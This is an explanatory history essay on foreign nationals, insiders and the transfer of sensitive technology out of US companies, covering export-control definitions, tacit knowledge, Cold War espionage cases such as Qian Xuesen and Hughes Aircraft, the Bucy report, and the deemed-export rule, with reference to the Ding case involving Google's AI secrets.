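# Foreign nationals and the transfer of sensitive technology out of US companies: the cases, the policies they produced, and their bearing on AI companies

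## What counts as a foreign national, an insider and sensitive technology

Since 1950, US companies have repeatedly lost designs, manufacturing processes and research to programmes linked to foreign states. Hackers took some of this material from outside. Much of the rest left with people the companies had let in: employees, contractors and, occasionally, someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Congress, federal agencies and the companies changed their rules after many of these losses, and companies that develop advanced AI now work under the resulting rules.

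The people involved have little in common, and how the law treats them depends on their legal status, what left the company, and how closely a foreign state was involved. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired in 2019 as a software engineer for its data centres, copied internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, sold documents around 1980 to a Polish intelligence officer who had befriended him. An engineer who resigns after fifteen years and joins a foreign competitor without taking any papers has usually committed no crime, though she takes a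 great deal of skill with her.

### Categories of person

A foreign national is anyone who is not a US citizen. The term includes graduate students on visas and permanent residents ("green card" holders), who may live and work in the country indefinitely but remain citizens of another country. A naturalised citizen, who was born a citizen of another country and later became a US citizen, is not a foreign national.

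Export-control law uses a narrower category, the foreign person. Under the export-control statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, an individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a permanent resident or another "protected individual", chiefly a refugee or someone with asylum. The separate rules for arms exports, in *§ 120.63* of the Code of Federal Regulations, treat individuals in nearly the same way but also cover foreign companies, foreign governments and international organisations.

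An engineer from Shanghai who joins a US chip company on a work visa is both a foreign national and a foreign person, and the company may need a licence before it shows her certain designs. Once she has a green card, she is still a foreign national but no longer a foreign person, so the company does not need a licence to show her those designs. If she later becomes a US citizen, she is no longer a foreign national either.

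Many institutions blur the two terms. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, notes that people often use them as synonyms, and UTMB's *Foreign National Policy Term Definition*, from a Texas medical university, defines "foreign national" to exclude green-card holders. Federal rules also differ on who counts as a US person. Under *§ 202.256* of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of a Justice Department rule on access to sensitive data, anyone physically in the United States is a US person, including a citizen of a "country of concern". The engineer on the work visa is therefore a foreign person under one set of rules and a US person under another, so a company that uses "foreign nationals" in a security policy has to say which group it means.

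An insider, by contrast, is anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's information, regardless of nationality. Several of the best-known defendants were insiders and US citizens. A jury convicted Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer, of conspiring to take turbine designs from General Electric (GE). He had immigrated from China in 1993 and become a citizen in 2004, four years before GE hired him, according to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States v. Zheng* (2024). Dongfan Chung, who kept aerospace documents from Boeing at his home, was also a naturalised citizen, and Bell was American by birth. Walter Liew, a California engineer who sold a DuPont chemical process to Chinese companies, was a naturalised citizen too, but he relied on DuPont's people and was never an insider there himself.

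A rule that kept foreign nationals away from sensitive work would have covered Ding but none of these four men. Famous prosecutions are a poor sample for estimating how often each group steals, and they cannot establish whether screening by nationality reduces losses, but they do show that such screening leaves a large gap.

### Documents, samples and skill

"Sensitive technology" has no single legal definition. It usually means controlled technology or a trade secret, and a given design may be both. Technology is controlled if it falls within a government list of things that need a licence to go to particular countries or people. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret as almost any financial, scientific or technical information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. A soft-drink formula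 can therefore be a trade secret without appearing on any government list.

The requirement that owners take reasonable measures to keep their information secret is unusual in the law of theft. The U.S. Department of Justice illustrated this in a 2006 manual for prosecutors. Taking an unlocked bicycle from a public park is theft, but taking the bicycle's design plans does not violate the trade-secret statute if the owner left them lying in the same park.

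Documents and files are the easiest things to take out of a company, and their removal is usually the easiest to prosecute, because copying tends to leave traces on the company's machines. They also reach the recipient complete, and anyone can copy them again.

A physical sample, such as a seal, a chip or a prototype, shows what the finished article looks like, but often not how it was made. The statute excludes reverse engineering from its list of improper means, so a competitor who buys a product on the open market may take it apart. In a case about aircraft brake assemblies, which the Justice Department manual cites, a federal appeals court remarked that measurements could not be trade secrets if the parts were easy to take apart and measure. The samples worth stealing are mostly those not yet on sale. One of Zheng's companies in China drafted an agreement to supply test samples of a turbine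 seal to an aerospace university in Shenyang.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. The sociologists of technology Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for its importance. They described explicit knowledge as information that people can write down, store and pass on impersonally, and tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. For example, a bread recipe is explicit knowledge, while the ability to tell from the feel of the dough that it needs another minute is tacit.

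MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A state that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them. The evidence came from the history of how the weapons spread and from designers' memories of their work. Designers have some reason to rate their own craft highly, but that bias can't as easily explain the staffing of Los Alamos. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, like many people today, thought the bomb was a matter of physics and fissile material. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would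 be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Political scientists have extended the point to conventional weapons. An older view in international relations is that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can free-ride on the leaders' research. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this advantage has shrunk as weapons have become more complex. It compares Imperial Germany, which managed to build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, with China, which a century later was struggling to match US stealth fighters despite modern communications and cyber-espionage. Their shorter piece, *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), says that China would still have to go through long and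 expensive trial and error, and that shortcuts "will go only so far".

Two comparisons cannot establish a general law. The argument also concerns machines that somebody has to build, so it applies less well to a stolen file that works as it is, such as the weights of a trained AI model. Weights are the numbers the model consists of, and anyone with suitable computers can run them.

If the missing knowledge is in people's heads, a state can hire those people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, governments worried that aspiring nuclear powers would recruit its unemployed weapons scientists. China has made recruitment a policy through its Thousand Talents Program, which dates from 2008. It is a talent programme, a state-backed scheme that pays experts abroad to bring their skills to the sponsoring country. According to evidence at Zheng's trial, it offered salaries, research funds and laboratory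 space to people who would transmit knowledge gained in the United States. The programme selected Zheng in 2012.

How much a single recruit can contribute depends on what the employer already has. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Michael Aaron Dennis in a CIA journal, gives a partial list of what a would-be nuclear state needs, including fissile material, physicists, chemists, processing plants, computing power and institutions able to manage a large construction project. One experienced engineer cannot supply all of that, but can save years for a firm that has the factory, money and staff and is stuck on a single step. Hiring and theft also work well together, because an experienced person can tell which of 14,000 stolen pages matter.

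Criminal law protects this knowledge only in part. Carrying a secret in one's memory is no defence, because the statute covers information "whether tangible or intangible", and the Justice Department manual told prosecutors that they could charge someone for using or passing on a memorised trade secret. The statute does not cover general skill. Congress feared that prosecuting people for their experience would "unduly endanger legitimate and desirable economic behavior", according to the legislative record quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *1127. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*. A chemist therefore commits a crime by reciting a memorised confidential formula to a rival, but not by bringing the rival a general skill at making the product, even if the skill is worth more to the rival. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, employees are freest to take the knowledge that is hardest to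 replace.

### How close the state stands

Foreign governments were involved in these cases to very different degrees. At one extreme, a government directs the theft. An intelligence officer picks the company, cultivates an employee and pays for the documents, as happened with Bell. Identifying the officer largely establishes the link to the state.

In other cases a state-owned firm buys the technology. Prosecutors alleged that Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and its subsidiaries signed contracts worth roughly $28 million with Liew between 1998 and 2011 and received DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The indictment also alleged that Chinese officials had enlisted Liew to get it. A court sentenced Liew to 15 years in 2014. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026), the government permanently dropped its charges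 against the Pangang companies on 13 July 2026, six days after their trial had begun, and gave no reason.

A company's ties to a foreign government can be enough to support an espionage charge without giving the company immunity from prosecution. In the litigation, Pangang claimed the immunity that foreign states enjoy, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2021 because the immunity statute requires direct majority ownership by the state. The espionage statute's test for a "foreign instrumentality" is much looser and covers any organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates.

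A private start-up whose founder hopes for state money is further removed from the state. Zheng and Ding had both founded companies in China in fields that the government wanted to develop, and had looked to public bodies for support or business. Neither court had evidence that the Chinese government had ordered anything.

The distinction affects the outcome of cases because Congress created two crimes. Economic espionage is trade-secret theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, and it carries up to 15 years in prison. Ordinary trade-secret theft does not require a foreign link and carries up to 10 years.

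Zheng argued that "espionage" must mean an operation that a government had sponsored or coordinated. The Justice Department had taken a similar view in its own manual in 2006 for cases where the beneficiary was a business. The Second Circuit rejected Zheng's argument in 2024, holding that a "volunteer spy" is as guilty as one recruited and run by a government. Guilt depends on the defendant's own intent or knowledge, and the benefit may be strategic or reputational as well as economic. The judges cited Zheng's requests for local-government funding, his progress reports to officials and the promise in company brochures to fill a gap in China's technology. They held that a jury could even find from this evidence that the start-ups were themselves foreign instrumentalities.

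In Ding's case, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, also agreed in 2025 that the law required no state sponsorship, but he doubted that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government "as opposed to benefiting himself", according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

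Two engineers with similar ambitions can face different maximum sentences if one approached the government before taking files and prosecutors can prove only that the other did so afterwards. Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came mainly from the following September and October. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct. Zheng had been courting provincial officials since 2016, before the transfers of GE files described at his trial began in June 2017.

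Sanctions do not require the same proof. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four connected investment entities under a law aimed at foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant trade-secret theft. Ding was appealing his conviction by then, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

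### The rules that apply

Three sets of rules cover most of this subject. Export control law requires a licence to release certain technology to a foreign person, even inside the United States, where such a release is called a deemed export. Criminal trade-secret law punishes anyone, citizen or not, who takes or misuses a particular secret. Security rules for government contractors require companies that handle classified work to vet and monitor the people with access to it. Nearly all of these people are US citizens, because only citizens can normally hold a security clearance.

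## Cold War cases and the turn from controlling goods to controlling know-how, 1950–1990

None of these rules existed in its present form in 1950. Under the Export Control Act of 1949, the Commerce Department could refuse licences for strategic goods bound for the Soviet bloc, and the United States and its allies had just set up CoCom, a committee in Paris that kept a common list of embargoed items. The statute mentioned technical data, but the lists dealt mainly with physical goods such as machine tools and metals. They gave officials no way to restrict an engineer because of what he knew. When officials decided that Qian Xuesen knew too much, they turned to immigration law, which two parts of the government used for opposite purposes.

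### Qian Xuesen

Qian (Tsien Hsue-shen in American documents of the time) came to the United States from China in 1935. He moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) the next year to study under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán. There he joined the "Suicide Squad", a group of students testing rockets. According to Caltech Archives' *Qian (Xuesen) Papers, 1946-1954*, the group's research attracted the military funding that established the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Qian also advised Aerojet, which von Kármán and several colleagues founded in 1942 to make rockets for the military. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany, with the rank of colonel, to study the V-2 missile and question its designers.

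By 1949 he held a chair in jet propulsion at Caltech. He was still a Chinese citizen but had applied for American citizenship, according to the historian Zuoyue Wang's *Chinese American Scientists and U.S.-China Scientific Relations* (2002). He had been a permanent resident since 1947, so in today's terms he was a foreign national but not a foreign person.

In June 1950 the Army revoked Qian's security clearance on suspicion that he had belonged to the Communist Party. In the 1930s he had gone to gatherings of Caltech friends that investigators later described as meetings of a party cell. He denied membership. He could no longer do much of his work, and he planned to leave for China. Customs agents seized his baggage after a packing company reported papers marked "Secret" and "Confidential", and the Immigration and Naturalization Service held him for two weeks. Officials who examined the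 papers found nothing still classified.

At Qian's deportation hearing, an official asked whether he would fight for the United States in a war with Communist China. According to Wang, Qian paused for a long time, then answered that his essential allegiance was to the people of China. He said he would fight on the American side if its war aim was the good of the Chinese people, and that he thought it would be.

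The immigration service wanted to deport Qian as a subversive, but the Pentagon and the State Department wanted to keep him out of China, whose troops were fighting Americans in Korea. The government issued a deportation order but declined to carry it out, and for five years Qian could not leave Los Angeles County without permission. Officials hoped that his military knowledge would go out of date during that time. He taught, did unclassified research and wrote a textbook on control systems.

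The government soon applied the same reasoning to people who had never had access to secret information. As late as October 1949, a State Department official had said it was desirable for as many Chinese students as possible to go home and use what they had learned. In September 1951, according to Wang's *Transnational Science during the Cold War* (2010), officials in Honolulu stopped nine students from reboarding their ship to China after an excursion ashore. They received a letter warning that they could be fined $5,000 or imprisoned for five years if they left. Other students in science, technology, agriculture and medicine who had applied to leave received similar letters. In a 1954 appeal to President Eisenhower, a group of the students pointed out that their training had "involved no codes of secrecy".

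The ban on leaving kept some Chinese students and scientists in the United States and delayed the return of others. Wang estimates in *The Cold War and the Reshaping of Transnational Science in China* that of about 5,000 in the country after the revolution, roughly 4,000 stayed and about 1,200 went back during the 1950s. Many of those who stayed had their own reasons, including jobs and doubts about the new Chinese government, so the figures do not show how many stayed because of the ban.

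Negotiations between the United States and China allowed Qian to leave. China was holding American airmen and civilians, and a Chinese military tribunal had sentenced 13 Americans to prison in November 1954, according to the State Department's history of the negotiations. The two countries' ambassadors began talks in Geneva on 1 August 1955. The United States lifted Qian's travel ban three days later, and he sailed in September. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, the two sides agreed on 10 September that Chinese civilians in the United States and American civilians in China were entitled to go home. Wang describes the result as an exchange of Qian and other scientists for American prisoners.

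In China, Qian took charge of an institute of mechanics and then of the new missile research academy. The biographer Iris Chang credited him with starting and overseeing China's first missiles, its first satellite and the systems that tracked them. She also credited him with a management structure that let experts at different levels work together, in a passage that appears in Wenxuecity's *Qian Xuesen Laid Foundation For Space Rise in China*.

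#### Did expelling him give away more than he could have stolen?

Dan Kimball, a Navy under secretary who had tried to keep Qian in the country, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Many people who retell the story go further and claim that expelling Qian transferred more than he could ever have stolen. The evidence for what his expulsion transferred is much better than the evidence for what he could have stolen.

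Qian had only modest secrets to steal. The American and German missiles he knew well were the V-2, rockets that helped aircraft take off, and some short-range weapons. Before his release, the Defense Department conceded that any classified information he knew was quite possibly outdated and already known in the Soviet bloc. No public evidence shows that he passed secrets to anyone. A congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox nevertheless reported in 1999 that the spying allegations against him "are presumed to be true". Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *The Cox Committee and the Tsien Case* (1999) pointed out that the committee had said Qian worked on the Titan missile programme, but the Titan contract dates from October 1955, five years after he lost his clearance and a month after he left the country. Chang told the newsletter that she could not rule out that he was a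 spy but would need to see evidence.

Qian's contribution to China is harder to measure. Wang writes that the government decided to launch its missile programme in large part because Qian had returned. According to a second-hand account, Premier Zhou Enlai said that getting him back was enough to make the long negotiations with the Americans worthwhile. The returnees as a group clearly mattered too. Nine of the 23 scientists China honoured in 1999 for its nuclear, missile and satellite work had come back between 1949 and 1957.

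But China had another supplier in the Soviet Union, which helped build or equip more than 300 large industrial projects in the 1950s and extended its weapons aid to missile technology from 1957, according to a Wilson Center paper on Soviet policy. China's first ballistic missile was a copy of the Soviet R-2, which was developed from the V-2. In August 1957 a Chinese trade mission that included Liang Sili, an engineer with a doctorate from Cincinnati, was in Switzerland trying to buy missiles on the black market. The mission was close to succeeding when it learned that Moscow would provide prototypes, and it visited Siemens factories in West Germany instead.

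Without Qian, China would therefore probably still have had R-2s to copy. The stronger argument for his importance is about the period after 1960, when the Soviet advisers had gone home and the Chinese had to design larger missiles themselves. Zhang Jinfu, a former party chief of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, recalled that the academy's own work on boosters, begun after Qian's return, had kept the programme from reaching a dead end. Zhang had a stake in this account, and we can't know how the programme would have fared under another director.

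So it is reasonable to believe that Qian was worth more to China than any papers he could have carried in 1950, though how many years he saved is unknown. The US government kept him from leaving for five years and then traded him, so "expelling" is a loose word for what happened. The detention made his secrets outdated, as intended, but did little to reduce his ability to teach, choose problems and run a large engineering organisation.

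### The Bucy report

For twenty years after Qian left, export officials continued to judge most applications by the product. They asked how fast a computer was or how accurately a machine tool cut, and whether the buyer might put it to military use. Détente, the easing of relations with Moscow in the early 1970s, brought many more applications and a few sales that looked like mistakes. In 1972 the government let a Vermont company sell the Soviet Union 164 machines for grinding miniature ball bearings, which are used in missile guidance systems. Critics later blamed the sale for making Soviet missiles more accurate, although specialists disagreed about how much difference the machines made.

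The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, set up a task force on the problem under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments. The task force studied the airframe, jet engine, instrument and semiconductor industries, and published *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, usually called the Bucy report, in February 1976.

The task force mainly argued that a country gains little lasting ability from buying a product and a great deal from learning to design and make it. For example, a buyer cannot learn from a finished chip the temperatures, timings, purity levels and tests that allow a factory to make thousands of good ones. The task force wanted controls to concentrate on detailed design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" equipment that completes a production line, and products that come with extensive instruction in how to operate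 or maintain them.

It also ranked ways of transferring technology, judging them more effective the more actively the supplier and recipient worked together. Turnkey factories, which the supplier builds and hands over in working order, ranked near the top, along with joint ventures, licences with extensive teaching, training, and technical exchanges with continuing contact. Engineering documents and consulting ranked lower. Sales of finished products without operating data, trade exhibits and sales literature ranked at the bottom.

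The order follows from how well each method passes on tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill described earlier. In a joint venture, the recipient's engineers can make a mistake, ask why it happened and try again with someone who has seen the same fault before, while someone reading a stolen manual has to work out the cause alone.

The task force proposed judging individual licences by whether the technology would be a revolutionary or an evolutionary advance for the country receiving it. It said the government should refuse revolutionary advances and could allow evolutionary ones. The task force put little faith in buyers' promises about how they would use an export, because once engineers have learned a process, nobody can stop them from applying it to weapons.

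The evidence for this was mostly the judgement of experienced industrialists and officials, who had no data set of transfers and outcomes. Some of them worked for companies that sold products abroad and would have benefited from looser controls on products. Still, the industrialists advised the government to restrict licences and joint ventures, which also earned their companies money, and their account fits what happened with Qian.

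Congress adopted much of the scheme in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The act defined technology as information and know-how for designing, producing or using goods, and a 1985 amendment specified that this included intangible forms such as training and technical services. The 1979 act also required the Secretary of Defense to list militarily critical technologies, with emphasis on "arrays of design and manufacturing know-how", keystone equipment, and goods that come with sophisticated know-how. An item belonged on the list if the controlled countries lacked it and it would significantly advance one of their military systems.

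The Militarily Critical Technologies List, first issued in 1980, was far broader than intended. The military services and their contractors each had reasons to add technologies, and few people had a reason to remove any. Most of the list was classified, so exporters could not use it to find out what the government considered critical. It also had no legal force of its own, because licence requirements came from the Commerce Department's control list. Bucy's task force had hoped to replace controls on products with controls on know-how, but the product controls largely stayed in place alongside the new ones.

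### Three buyers of company secrets

A government that could not license a process or build a joint factory could still try to buy documents and materials from someone with access. Three prosecutions in the 1980s showed how such purchases worked, though a foreign state was behind the purchases in only two of the cases.

#### Hughes Aircraft, 1981

Marian Zacharski arrived in the United States to sell lathes for the Polish American Machine Company, or POLAMCO. He was not an intelligence officer at first, according to Texas Public Radio (2021). In 1977 he met William Bell, the Hughes radar engineer, who lived in the same apartment complex near Los Angeles. Bell was short of money, and Zacharski befriended him and eventually began paying him for documents.

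Bell testified that he photographed Hughes documents from late 1978 until April 1981 and gave them to Zacharski and other agents, as UPI's *Polish Spy Sentenced To Life Term in Prison* (1981) reported. Some handovers took place in Europe. An FBI affidavit put the payments at about $110,000 in cash and $60,000 in gold coins, according to Polish Greatness (2011), a blog on Polish history.

The material included more than 20 highly classified reports on future weapons, according to a public Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) report cited in the Wall Street Journal's *Convicted Spy Gave Polish Agent Details of Stealth, B1 Bombers and F15* (1982). It covered radar for the B-1 and Stealth bombers and the system that let American fighters find and shoot at aircraft flying below them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The CIA estimated that the documents would save the Soviet Union hundreds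 of millions of dollars in research by letting its engineers start from proven designs. The agency was guessing at an adversary's budget, and it was arguing for tighter controls in the same report.

The lead that exposed the spying came from the Polish side, not from Hughes, after Bell had been copying files for more than two years. Accounts differ on who provided it. Polish Greatness credits a Polish diplomat who exposed Zacharski while seeking asylum. The Brush Pass, an intelligence newsletter, follows a book by the journalist John Pomfret in crediting a secret CIA source inside Polish intelligence, code-named Caribou. Officials cited the case as an example of serious security lapses in defence industries, according to *Polish Businessman, Accused as Spy, Goes on Trial*.

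Bell confessed, pleaded guilty and became the main witness against Zacharski, whose lawyer attacked Bell's "monumental" self-interest in securing a conviction. A judge gave Zacharski life in prison and Bell eight years and a $10,000 fine. Zacharski went home in a 1985 spy exchange. In the 1990s Poland appointed him to run its intelligence service, but he soon resigned after objections, including a public rebuke from President Lech Wałęsa, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Spy Resigns Polish Intelligence Post*.

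#### IBM and Hitachi, 1982

The second buyer, Hitachi, was a private company with a commercial motive. It made large computers that competed with IBM's and had to run the same software, so early knowledge of IBM's next designs was very valuable to it. IBM was developing its new machines in secret under the code name Adirondack, according to *The Japanese Conspiracy* (1989), a text in the House of Representatives record.

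Hitachi had already obtained some of the Adirondack workbooks when it asked a California consultant, Maxwell Paley, to help it get more. Paley, who had once worked for IBM, told the company about the request. The FBI had meanwhile set up a false consulting firm, Glenmar Associates, with an agent posing as its president under the name Al Harrison. IBM supplied real confidential documents as bait, according to Time's *Now, from the FBI*. Mitsubishi Electric also approached Glenmar.

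The operation ended in June 1982, when Hitachi wired $495,000 to Glenmar and a senior engineer, Kenji Hayashi, came to collect the documents. Hitachi had paid $622,000 in all. Its lawyers planned to argue entrapment, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hitachi charges entrapment*, but the company pleaded guilty in February 1983. Time's *Hitachi pleads guilty* reported that the court fined Hitachi and Hayashi $10,000 each.

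The fine was a sixtieth of what Hitachi had spent on the documents. No general federal law yet made it a crime to steal a company's trade secrets, so prosecutors had charged a conspiracy to transport stolen property. IBM did better in a civil suit. Hitachi settled it by agreeing, among other things, to let IBM inspect Hitachi's new products for several years.

IBM could act early because it took the problem seriously and had security staff looking for it. Three months after the arrests, they confronted three senior employees at their desks, accused them of trying to sell secrets about the personal computer, and dismissed them, according to Time's *A vigilant internal security force fights industrial spying*. Hughes, which held far more dangerous secrets, had learned about Bell from the government.

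#### Aerojet and the Condor II, 1988

Abdelkader Helmy, a rocket engineer at Aerojet's plant near Sacramento, came from Egypt and had become a US citizen in 1987. Egyptian military officers recruited him to obtain materials for the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together. He knew which materials a solid-fuel missile needed and which American companies made them, and he bought them with the help of a salesman in Ohio.

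Customs agents tapped Helmy's telephone. In June 1988 they stopped a shipment of about 430 pounds of carbon-fibre material, used in rocket nozzles and heat shields, as the group was loading it onto an Egyptian military aircraft near Baltimore. He pleaded guilty the next year to exporting arms-related material without a licence, and a court sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

The easiest crime for prosecutors to prove was moving a physical object through an airport. But Egypt could have found carbon fibre without Helmy. It lacked someone who knew the right grade and supplier and how the parts fitted together. Controls based on a list of goods cover that kind of help only when it ends in a shipment.

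### The Farewell papers

Washington could not tell from individual cases whether Bell was an exception or part of a system. The answer came from Vladimir Vetrov, a colonel in the KGB directorate that collected Western science and technology. In 1981 he began passing documents to French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. President François Mitterrand told President Reagan about him at a summit that July. Vetrov handed over some 4,000 documents before Soviet police arrested him in 1982 for a killing unconnected with espionage. The authorities later discovered his spying and executed him.

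The papers described how Soviet weapons ministries sent requests for particular Western items and documents to the Military-Industrial Commission. The commission chose among the requests, set aside money and assigned the work to the KGB, military intelligence, trade officials and allied services such as Poland's. The ministries then reported what each acquisition had been worth to them. The CIA drew on this material in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The report estimated that the ministries made about 3,500 requests a year and that the collectors fully or partly met around a third of them.

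Ministries that wanted a larger share of the collection budget had reason to exaggerate their reported savings, and the CIA and the Pentagon had reason to repeat large numbers. The lists of requests and officers were more dependable because Western governments could act on them. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, and other countries expelled many more.

Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the response, later wrote that the United States also used the shopping list to feed the Soviets flawed designs, including defective chips and turbines. A related claim, that doctored software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, comes from a single memoir, and former Soviet officials have disputed it.

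The papers show how stolen documents could be more useful than Bucy's scheme implied. His task force had ranked documents well below training and joint ventures, which is probably right for a single stolen manual. But Soviet officials asked their engineers where they were stuck and then set out to get what they needed, so many of the documents reached people who already had the factory and most of the skill. Even so, Soviet industry did not catch up in microelectronics or computers, two of the fields where its collectors worked hardest.

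### What science kept open

The same concern soon extended to universities, because graduate teaching seemed an effective way for know-how to leak out. Bobby Inman, the deputy director of the CIA, warned scientists in January 1982 that they should accept some review of their work before publication or face harsher laws. That August, after the Defense Department intervened, authors withdrew about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego.

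The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine the problem. The panel included former defence officials and people from industry, and received classified briefings. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology and that some of it mattered militarily. The report attributed most of the damage to espionage, legal and illegal sales, and transfers through third countries, and very little to universities and open scientific exchange.

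The panel argued for "security by accomplishment", meaning that the country is safer if its research moves quickly than if it tries to hide results and slows itself down. It proposed leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met four conditions together:

- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
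- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources guarded it equally well.

For the few unclassified projects that qualified, the panel suggested limits in the research contract, such as letting the sponsor see papers before publication and barring nationals of certain countries from taking part directly. It also called for drastically cutting the Militarily Critical Technologies List. The panel accepted Bucy's point about production know-how and used it to keep controls off most academic work, which rarely involves production.

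The argument is weak because it relied on known losses. Intelligence agencies are more likely to find out about a stolen radar manual than about what a visiting researcher learned over two years in a laboratory, and the benefit of that visit may appear a decade later. In 1936, Qian's career would have looked harmless by the panel's test. But the same openness had brought him to Caltech, which gave the United States fifteen years of his work.

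President Reagan settled the policy on 21 September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under it, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required controlling federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it. Agencies were to avoid creating a category of unclassified but restricted research.

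That protection covers only fundamental research, which the directive defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves. A professor who publishes a new method for growing crystals is doing fundamental research, but a company scientist who improves the method and keeps the recipe secret is not, even if their work is nearly identical. The later rule on what companies may show their foreign employees kept this distinction.

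### How much stolen technology was worth

People in these debates assumed that stolen technology helped the thief, but they could rarely say by how much. The best measurement is for East Germany, in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, who used an archive that few intelligence services would let an outsider see.

East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its files in 1990, but a computer index of incoming reports survived and archivists later decoded it. The index shows when each report arrived, which informant supplied it, keywords describing its content and often how valuable the service considered it. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign reports from 1970 to 1989 to industrial sectors. They also estimated each sector's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour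 and capital, in West and East Germany.

They found that the productivity gap between West and East narrowed more in sectors that had recently received more espionage material relative to their size. They estimated that without industrial espionage, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger.

The service may have sent its spies to industries that planners were already favouring with money and talent, and that would have improved anyway. To address this, the study compared changes within sectors, allowed for the size of the existing gap and for other channels of technology transfer, and used the flow of reports from informants already in place. These steps make that explanation less likely, but they can't rule out the influence of every plan or investment that coincided with the spying.

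A relatively small number of high-quality reports produced most of the benefit, and the gains were larger in sectors already closer to the West German level. Both results bear on Bucy's argument, because they are what one would expect if a recipient needs skill of its own to use what it steals. They also suggest that the number of documents stolen, which prosecutors and intelligence agencies tend to count, is a poor guide to harm.

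The estimate has limits that affect how well it applies to other cases. Socialist prices and output figures make East German productivity hard to calculate. The two Germanies shared a language, technical standards and an industrial past, so East German engineers could probably use a West German document more easily than a Soviet or Chinese engineer could use an American one. The study also measures the gain to the thief's civilian economy, which may differ greatly from the loss to the victim or the value of one radar design in a war.

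East Germany still lagged far behind. *Seduced by Secrets* (2008), by the historian Kristie Macrakis, describes how the country's computer industry came to depend on copying Western machines, which kept it a generation behind. In 1988 the state celebrated a one-megabit memory chip that its engineers had developed using smuggled equipment and stolen designs, but it could make only small numbers of the chips, at many times the world price.

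## The deemed-export rule for foreign employees, from 1994

Under the deemed-export rule, the Commerce Department treats teaching a foreign employee a controlled process in the United States as an export to the employee's country, because the employee can take the knowledge home years later without shipping anything. The rule applies the Bucy report's concern with know-how to a company's own staff.

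### How a conversation becomes an export

Until 1994, Commerce Department regulations covered a release of technical data inside the United States only if the company knew or intended that the data would go abroad. The department then dropped that condition. In the Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), a former government lawyer attributed the change to industry requests for clearer wording. The inspector general's staff looked for more information, but the department had kept very few records of the change.

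The new wording was easier to apply, because a company no longer had to guess what an engineer planned to do with her knowledge. It was also much broader, because it covers foreign employees who stay in the United States as well as those who go home.

A company can release technology without handing over a document. An older text of the rule, *15 CFR § 734.2* (2014), includes "oral exchanges of information" among the forms of release, and looking at equipment can also count. A process engineer who explains a furnace setting over lunch, or leaves it on a shared screen during a meeting, may therefore be exporting it.

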